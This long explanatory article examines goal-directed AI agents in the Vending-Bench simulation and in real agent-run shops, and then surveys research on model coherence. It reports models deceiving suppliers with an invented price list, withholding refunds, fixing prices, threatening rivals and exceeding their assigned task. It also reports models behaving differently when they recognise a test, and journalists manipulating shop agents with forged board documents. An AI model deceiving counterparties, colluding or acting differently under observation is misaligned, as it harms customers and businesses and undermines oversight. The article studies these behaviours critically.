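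One simple tactic was to withhold refunds. When customers had a valid claim, Opus 5 mostly ignored their emails. In one run, it reasoned that this would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Opus 4.6 had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year. Its review at the end of the simulated year, quoted by the website Claude World, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

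These savings mattered little in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $110 in refunds per game, 1.5% of its final balance, and still beat Opus 5. A real business that never paid refunds would probably lose customers, but Opus 5 saw no sign that its simulated customers would punish it.

### Supply as leverage

Several agents went beyond the business they were given. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When some competitors became desperate for stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup. It also persuaded competitors to fix prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3.

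Fable 5 planned to use the same position to supply a competitor wholesale, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate his prices. In July, Opus 5 offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to set up a second machine, although its task was to manage one.

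The prompt included none of this. ChaosGPT's user had listed manipulation among its goals, but these agents had only been told to make money with a vending machine. A wholesale discount lets a direct competitor sell more cheaply, so generosity doesn't explain it, but it makes sense if the agent expects to earn more from the higher retail prices than it loses on the discount. The agents therefore took useful steps that nobody asked for, as the definition of consequentialist behaviour requires.

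### The invented price list

The clearest example comes from a solo run by Opus 5.5. On day 200 it needed better terms from a new supplier. It had been buying from a distributor called Eby-Brown, and Andon Labs prints both its reasoning and the email it sent. The plan is easiest to follow backwards from the goal:

1. The agent wants the highest possible balance, and cheaper goods would raise its profit on every sale.
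2. The new supplier is more likely to offer low prices if it believes that the agent is used to paying them.
3. The supplier will believe this only if the agent can name plausible prices for each product.
4. The agent therefore needs a list of false prices that are low but not absurd.

In its reasoning, the agent estimated that it had paid about 1.2 times a benchmark value for each product, and it set the invented prices on the list at about 0.95 times the benchmark. Every invented price should therefore be about 79% of the real one (0.95 / 1.2). A can of Coca-Cola that had cost the agent about $1.20 would be listed at $0.95.

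The agent wrote in the email that its previous distributor had supplied it "for months at roughly the prices below", but it had bought from that distributor for about three weeks. The list included Coca-Cola at 95 cents, Red Bull at 2 dollars and bottled water at 62 cents. Every price on the list was 78% to 80% of what the agent had paid.

Kambhampati's warning about reasoning text applies less here because the calculation and the email agree to within about a percentage point on every line. The agent worked out the false prices before using them, and their only use was to influence a supplier who had not yet made an offer.

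The same tactic had worked for Opus 5.5 on day 6 of another run. It was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the agent's cost per soda by about a quarter.

Other models have lied in similar ways. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had bought from competitors, and it ordered from that supplier only once more. Grok 4.7 claimed that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for soda when the real price was $2.55.

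A false price could also be an honest mistake, since models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the false one on purpose. The first condition is weaker evidence of lying, because a model can overlook a number in its context, but the invented price list meets the second.

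Agents in 2023 also made things up, but the improvement that the Claude-1 agent invented misled only the agent itself. Opus 5.5 distinguished real prices from false ones and used the false ones only where they would help. An agent has to keep track of the truth to deceive someone consistently, so these lies are also evidence of coherence.

### Does ruthlessness pay?

If the harshest agents also earned the most, the benchmark might simply be rewarding misconduct. The results don't fit that pattern.

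| Model | Average solo balance (dollars) | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | invented quotes, joined cartels, withheld refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
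| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | invented quotes, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | 7,524 | quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2,992 | joined cartels, otherwise no deception found |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie. Opus 4.8, which had also stopped deceiving suppliers, earned the least of the models in the table. It lost money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than 9,000 dollars in a single run on an overpriced "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced its Coke well above the competition and did not lower the price when sales stopped, because it was following an approach it called "premium positioning". It also spent a lot of effort rewriting its strategy notes but did not find a good strategy.

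Yet even Opus 4.8 could reason about a rival's weaknesses. When another agent cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and its ally had much deeper reserves and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". This resembles the reasoning in the lemonade example, where a shop sells at a loss until its competitor gives up. So an agent can think ahead about a price war and still fail to keep its own machine stocked.

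Fable 5 was more aggressive than Opus 4.8 but did badly. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning effort, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, even though it started all the cartels.

In April, GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as Opus 4.6 had. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs confirms that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

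This result doesn't prove that honest agents earn more, either. In the solo version, GPT-5.5 earned over 3,000 dollars less than Opus 4.7. This may be because bargaining with suppliers matters most when no competitor can undercut the agent's prices, but no published comparison tests this. One earlier GPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also proposed a price agreement and immediately broke it, although Andon Labs describes the earlier GPT models as scoring well without misconduct.

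Ruthlessness and competence are therefore separate measurements, and a high score on one does little to predict the other. The models in the table differ in many ways besides honesty, including how their developers trained them. To measure how dishonesty affects earnings, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

### Few runs and a demanding prompt

Most of the averages come from only five or six runs. A simulated year costs 810 dollars in fees with GPT-6 Astra and 476 with Opus 5.5, so large samples are expensive. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of 2,094 dollars for Opus 5 and 1,181 for Opus 4.7. Their averages differ by only 245 dollars, so Opus 5's record may have been luck. The longer trend is more reliable, because the 10,000-dollar gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra is many times Astra's margin of 1,074.

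The evidence on how agents behave is weaker than the evidence on how much money they make. A single lie in one run shows that a model can plan a deception, but not how often it would. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers say the benchmark is more useful for individual observations than for ranking models by trustworthiness.

The prompt also encourages hard dealing, because an agent told only about its bank balance may reasonably conclude that its employer does not care how it earns the money. TechRepublic mentions a test by other researchers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI managers direct other AI systems. A clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. A similar rule might well prevent much of the lying in Vending-Bench.

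This objection weakens any claim about the agents' character, but it matters less for claims about their planning. The prompt set the goal of making money but did not include any instruction to multiply real prices by 0.79. The prompt also can't fully explain the misconduct, because GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and never lied.

### Agents that know it is a test

Many of these models suspect or know that they are in a simulation, and some take that as permission to misbehave. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It had earlier called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it as "market stabilization", noting that this gave it plausible deniability.

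Other models become more careful. In one run, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules", and elsewhere it considered whether a rival might report it. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that refused on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8's restraint is itself consequentialist, since it avoided collusion because of what might happen to it. Such an agent might collude once it learned that management never acts on complaints.

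Fable 5 was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

In November 2026, a model seemed to make less money because it recognized the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and remembered the paper about it. It recalled that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which is how Backlund and Petersson built the first version of the test. When a supplier closed down, the model suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for exam questions.

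Many of these guesses were right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But Fable 5.2 became timid. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. On late September's scores, twelfth place meant roughly $7,500 to $8,000, about half of what GPT-6 Astra earned. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the timid trading, though timidity would be a natural response to a world where everything might be a trap.

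Recognising a test can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), LessWrong contributor peralice gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If Fable 5.2 reacts to Vending-Bench in the same way, it may behave more honestly there than it would in a real shop.

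Anthropic has measured how often its models recognise a test and act on it. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), automated reviewers examined the models' internal states during safety audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes a model behave better or worse.

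The vending machine results suggest that models react differently when they think their world is fake, since Fable 5 became less scrupulous while Fable 5.2 became overcautious. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, accepts that the models know they are in a simulation but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss their behavior. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that current models do.

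## How do agents with open-ended goals fare outside simulations?

An agent that sells real goods to real people has less reason to treat its business as a game. Andon Labs has run such businesses since 2025, first with Anthropic and later on its own. Petersson said that models "behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Many agents in the Vending-Bench simulation lied to suppliers and refused refunds, while the live agents of 2025 tended to give their stock away.

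### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic called the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. If its balance fell below zero, it would go bankrupt.

Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to real customers on Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so part of the supply chain was simulated.

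The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The steepest loss came from metal cubes. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius bought many and sold them for less than it had paid.

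Claudius also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was handing them out again. It failed more from a lack of coherence than a lack of business knowledge, since it could recognise a sensible policy but did not stick to it.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee corrected this, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried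 to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described an imaginary meeting with security in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The episode resembles the Vending-Bench runs in which a small false belief grew into a crisis, except that this one ended after Claudius formed a second false belief.

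### Better models or better procedures?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes better business results. Claudius now had machines in San Francisco, New York and London and rarely lost money in a week, though it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Anthropic had made many changes since the first phase.

| Change | Reported result |
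|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) | No separate figure |
| Purchase cost always visible for items in stock | No separate figure |
| Mandatory checks of price and delivery time for new requests | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
| A second agent as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
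| A third agent for custom merchandise | Decent profits on many products |

Anthropic counts the mandatory checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its prompt now required it to research both before replying. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which records the lessons of past mistakes in checklists so that employees don't have to remember them. Such checks help an agent that forgets its own decisions within days.

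Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of its chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and decided whether Claudius could be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

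The newer models' contribution is harder to judge, because Anthropic changed models, prompts and tools during the same months, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. But evidence from Andon Labs' other machines suggests that a newer model was not enough. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. By August 2025, the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened.

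One of these agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the model that began Anthropic's second phase. During a "Happy Hour" it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck that a customer asked for. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. Another customer ordered a thousand of them, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the new credit. He ended up with almost $49,000 in credit without paying anything, and the agent praised this as a "brilliant business move".

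The agent did not work out that it had taken on about $493,000 in costs for $40 in revenue until someone asked whether the promotion was viable. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often got it to pursue that goal again.

People also prevented some of the worst mistakes in Anthropic's second phase. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human help, both with physical work and with getting out of trouble with customers.

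### The newsroom that wanted free snacks

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try both set-ups in its newsroom. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and recorded its contents. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished her account of the three weeks.

The first version again ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius then set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more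 than $1,000 in the red.

A week into the trial, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. For a while the new version refused special requests and price cuts. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story returned with forged company documents, according to which the business existed partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom and its board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash. After the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything was free again.

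Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up, making it lose track of its goals and rules. That could explain why it gave in after 140 messages, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the forged documents worked. An agent that remembered its goal might still obey a board decision it believed was real. A human manager would have called the owner to check. The second agent was no safeguard either, because it heard about the board's decision from the agent the journalist had already fooled.

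This test was deliberately hostile, and the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic sells. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran it, thought earlier models would have done much worse. The trial provides little evidence of how Claudius would have managed with customers who just wanted a snack. It does show that a new model, better tools and a supervisor were not enough to keep the agent pursuing its goal when people worked against it.

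### A boutique and a café

By spring 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a launch post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that the machine at Anthropic had become boring after six months because it ran so well, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening Pion, its platform for agent-run businesses, to others.

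Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was the harder test. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its task was to run the shop at a profit.

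Luna found contractors to renovate the premises, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants. It also wrote a staff handbook and designed a logo. It chose stock less well. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes and scents. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

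The shop soon lost about $13,000, the Ukrainian site bzh.life reported in the spring, citing Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. By September only $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to a newspaper report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It is unclear which costs come out of this budget, but five months' rent alone would be $37,500. Even a good shopkeeper might not have made a profit there in the first five months, and there was no human-run shop to compare it with.

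How much Luna runs the shop is also debatable. Fortune describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers, but the newspaper reporter wrote that people have to approve everything Luna decides. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff. One shop assistant told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and "an AI that has a checklist" assisted him. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because going there would have left the sales floor empty. But he also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off.

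In August, Luna fired an employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the employee had repeatedly arrived late, leaving the shop closed for hours, and had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission. Luna took months to act because it had lost track of its own handbook. Once Andon Labs reminded it of the rules, it decided to dismiss the employee and followed the proper procedure. It then recommended a replacement who had missed their first scheduled interview.

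Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with a Google Gemini model called Mona in charge. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive than the café's finances justify. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that within a few weeks the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. It drew 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the experiment.

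Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own post. A barista interviewed in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* was happy with the pay, but said Mona sent messages in the middle of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself.

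### Several agents with one goal

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. In April 2025 it asked four of them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Later the agents had to write a story and present it to 100 people in person. About two dozen people came to the event, which was held in a San Francisco park.

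These results are real, since strangers gave money and turned up, but they are weak evidence of strategy. Visitors could advise the agents during the fundraising, and people who follow such a project may donate or attend because AI agents are asking.

### Why live businesses lag behind simulated ones

The most obvious difference is that real customers try to trick the agent. In the simulation, a dishonest supplier can overcharge it, but no group of people tries to talk it into giving products away. Andon Labs usually recorded several attempts a day to trick the agent at each of its machines. One group created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The scaffold showed the agent only the users' names, so it could not tell the two profiles apart. The order failed because a person had to approve the purchase.

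The agents made this easier by trying to please everyone, a tendency that Anthropic and Andon Labs both attribute to the agents' training as helpful assistants. The tendency even affected how they lied. Most of the false statements in Andon Labs' report served to satisfy a customer, whereas Opus 5.5 invented prices in the simulation to get a better deal. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when the questioner doubted this, it supplied a name and a list of settings for the program. Another agent, asked who made sure that prices were fair, invented a pricing team of four.

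Timing may partly explain this contrast. Most of the ruthless agents in Vending-Bench ran on models from 2026, while the generous shopkeepers ran on models from 2025. Petersson told Inc. magazine that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals. A current model might well resist the journalists better, but it might also refuse the refunds that Claudius gave.

Live agents also get poorer information. In Vending-Bench, the program gives the agent an accurate count of the machine's stock. The newsroom's machine had no sensors, so Claudius had only the stock information that Stern entered. Luna sees its shop partly through photographs, and has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked for somebody to remove it. The effects of a decision are harder to identify, too. If Luna stocks fewer candles and sales fall, the cause may be the smaller stock,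 the weather or the end of the publicity. Researchers can't rerun the year to find out, as they could in a simulation.

Physical work adds delays and gives people another chance to correct the agent, as the baristas did with the eggs, so the live agents look more competent than they are. Still, a human shopkeeper would have noticed the missing stove on the first day.

### Has a live agent planned for weeks ahead?

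An employee suggested Claudius's most promising business idea, a "Custom Concierge" service that took advance orders for unusual products. In the second phase, the sales targets came from another agent, which Anthropic had installed to set them. Andon Labs reports that its agents often worked towards entering new markets and finding more customers, but concludes that they struggled with long-term planning.

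The opening of Andon Market is a better candidate. Andon Labs supplied the premises, the money and the goal, and Luna had to work out what a shop needs before it can open. Renovating the premises and hiring staff brought in no money at the time and made sense only as preparation for later sales, so these steps fit the definition of consequentialist behaviour in a modest way. But any guide for new shop owners would list them, so Luna could have followed a familiar pattern without weighing alternatives.

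Luna may have gone further. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name written 13 days after the opening, claims that Luna had built relationships with local artists, arranged to sell goods on consignment and launched a book club. It argues that curiosity brings people in once, but the quality of the shop has to bring them back. This is the right kind of reasoning, because it doesn't take early sales as proof that the shop is good, and it prepares for the novelty to wear off. However, the post is Luna's own account, and agents have often reported successes that never happened. In September a visiting reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon.

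The handbook is stronger evidence against long-range planning. Luna had written rules for a situation that might come up later, as a manager with foresight would. When the situation arose, it did not apply them for months, until people reminded it. Published accounts of these businesses contain no clear case of an agent that formed its own plan, pursued it for several weeks and revised it in light of the results. An example would be Luna ordering fewer candles in October to save money for Christmas stock, then changing the order after the first week's sales.

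## Do more capable models behave more coherently?

Luna could write a staff handbook but failed for months to apply its rules. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, suspects that agents usually become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He proposed this "hot mess theory of intelligence" in March 2023, three weeks before the release of AutoGPT.

Sohl-Dickstein questioned the common argument that very intelligent AI could be dangerous because it would pursue a single goal relentlessly, so even a small error in the goal could lead to disaster. He objected that humans, seemingly the smartest creatures on the planet, keep changing their goals and sabotaging their own plans. He also thought that acting only for one goal is a very strict requirement, which should be harder for a system to meet as it grows more complex.

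### Ranking animals, people and companies

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. The coherence question asked both how well one fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

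One set of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, and another set judged their coherence. Within each category, those considered smarter were usually considered less coherent. The raters also found machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. His raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed wildly, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. A single goal explains a thermostat better than a large company, which has hundreds of goals, but that doesn't mean the company undermines itself. People may also see incoherence when they don't understand what an entity is doing.

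Even if the theory is right, smarter agents could still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If raw capability doubles while the coherent share falls from 80% to 60%, effective capability still rises by half.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The survey measured opinions about models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, measured the models' errors. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

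error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer is 10.

| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
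|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 or 14, equally often | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 acts as if it had the wrong target. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 is just as far off, but no single wrong target would explain its errors. If a model alternates between 12 and 14, its error is mostly consistent, with a little noise.

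Multiple-choice options have no numerical distance between them, so for those tests Hägele and colleagues applied a version of the formula to the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Two other versions gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples, with three attempts for each set.

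### Longer runs have less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much reasoning or how many actions a model typically needed. Variance made up a larger share of the error on the longer tasks. This held for all the tasks and frontier models they measured. But the pattern could just reflect difficulty, because models reason longer about hard questions and have more to guess at.

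To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent. The same was true of software repairs with more actions.

One critic has suggested that the greater spread in answers may instead come from the questions. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long argument could plausibly end at any of them. The spread would then not show that the model had become incoherent.

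Longer reasoning is probably not harmful in itself. When the researchers used a setting that let the models reason for longer, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Instead, a model may write more because it has lost track of the problem.

Combining several attempts also made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, but bias did not change. In the example above, the average of many answers of 7 and 13 is close to 10, while the average of many 13s is still 13. An agent can rarely average its actions this way. For example, it can't send a supplier 32 different orders and receive the average.

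### Larger models, fewer errors, more variance

Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors were no more consistent in larger models and sometimes less so, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

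Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Given a position, the model wrote the next step, and during the test it continued from wherever its own steps had led. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions.

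A model can therefore fail less often while its remaining failures become more random. In this made-up example, the correct answer is again 10.

| Model | Answers | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 10 or 12, equally often | 2 | 0.5 |
| Large | 10 in nine attempts out of ten, otherwise 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The large model is right 90% of the time and never misses by more than 1, yet it has the highest error incoherence.

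If a model is wrong in a share p of its attempts, always in the same way, the formula gives an error incoherence of 1 − p. An agent that told a supplier the same lie in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99, even if it had planned the lie carefully. So a high score doesn't rule out a rare but systematic failure.

### The objections and the reply

Critics on an online AI safety forum objected first to the name "error incoherence". People usually call an agent incoherent when its actions work against each other, but this measure compares only the errors across separate attempts. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0, the score for perfect coherence. An excellent rock, paper, scissors player would vary its moves on purpose, and a comparison between games would count this as variance.

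One critic also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because most of its experiments showed error incoherence falling or staying the same in larger models. The same critic disputed what the optimiser experiment shows about goals, arguing that a small model that ends up far from the lowest point may lack the skill to do the calculation, rather than have the skill and use it for the wrong goal. Others pointed out that developers are explicitly trying to build agents that can complete long, difficult tasks, which requires coherence in the ordinary sense.

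One of the paper's authors accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the safety implications. Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

The group did not withdraw its main claim. In another reply, it argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to influence how that error divides into bias and variance. More capable models could therefore still fail in unpredictable ways. The group expects these failures to resemble industrial accidents, such as an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant getting distracted by French poetry. It makes an exception for bad goals that training has rewarded, because a model might pursue those consistently.

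The finding about length helps predict how an agent will fail at a long task with a correct result, but it reveals much less about open-ended goals. Bias has to be measured against a correct result, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, and the goal "increase net worth" has none. The large differences between runs of the same model in the vending machine simulations look like variance, but nobody can calculate what share of the error they represent. The experiments also used models from 2025, so they don't show how today's strongest models fail.

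### Do models have consistent preferences?

An agent that chooses actions for their later effects needs a consistent way to rank those effects. Suppose it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. It could then keep swapping one for another forever, each time for one it preferred.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 18 openly available and five proprietary models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had the models choose between two at a time. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. The share fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

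The researchers then tried to give every outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model values it. Because a model doesn't always make the same choice, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. This formula described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

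A model's stated preferences may shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues addressed part of this problem by presenting each pair of options in both orders and pooling the answers, and they report that larger models were more consistent across such variations. Pooling produces a stable average, but an agent at work acts on only one version of its instructions.

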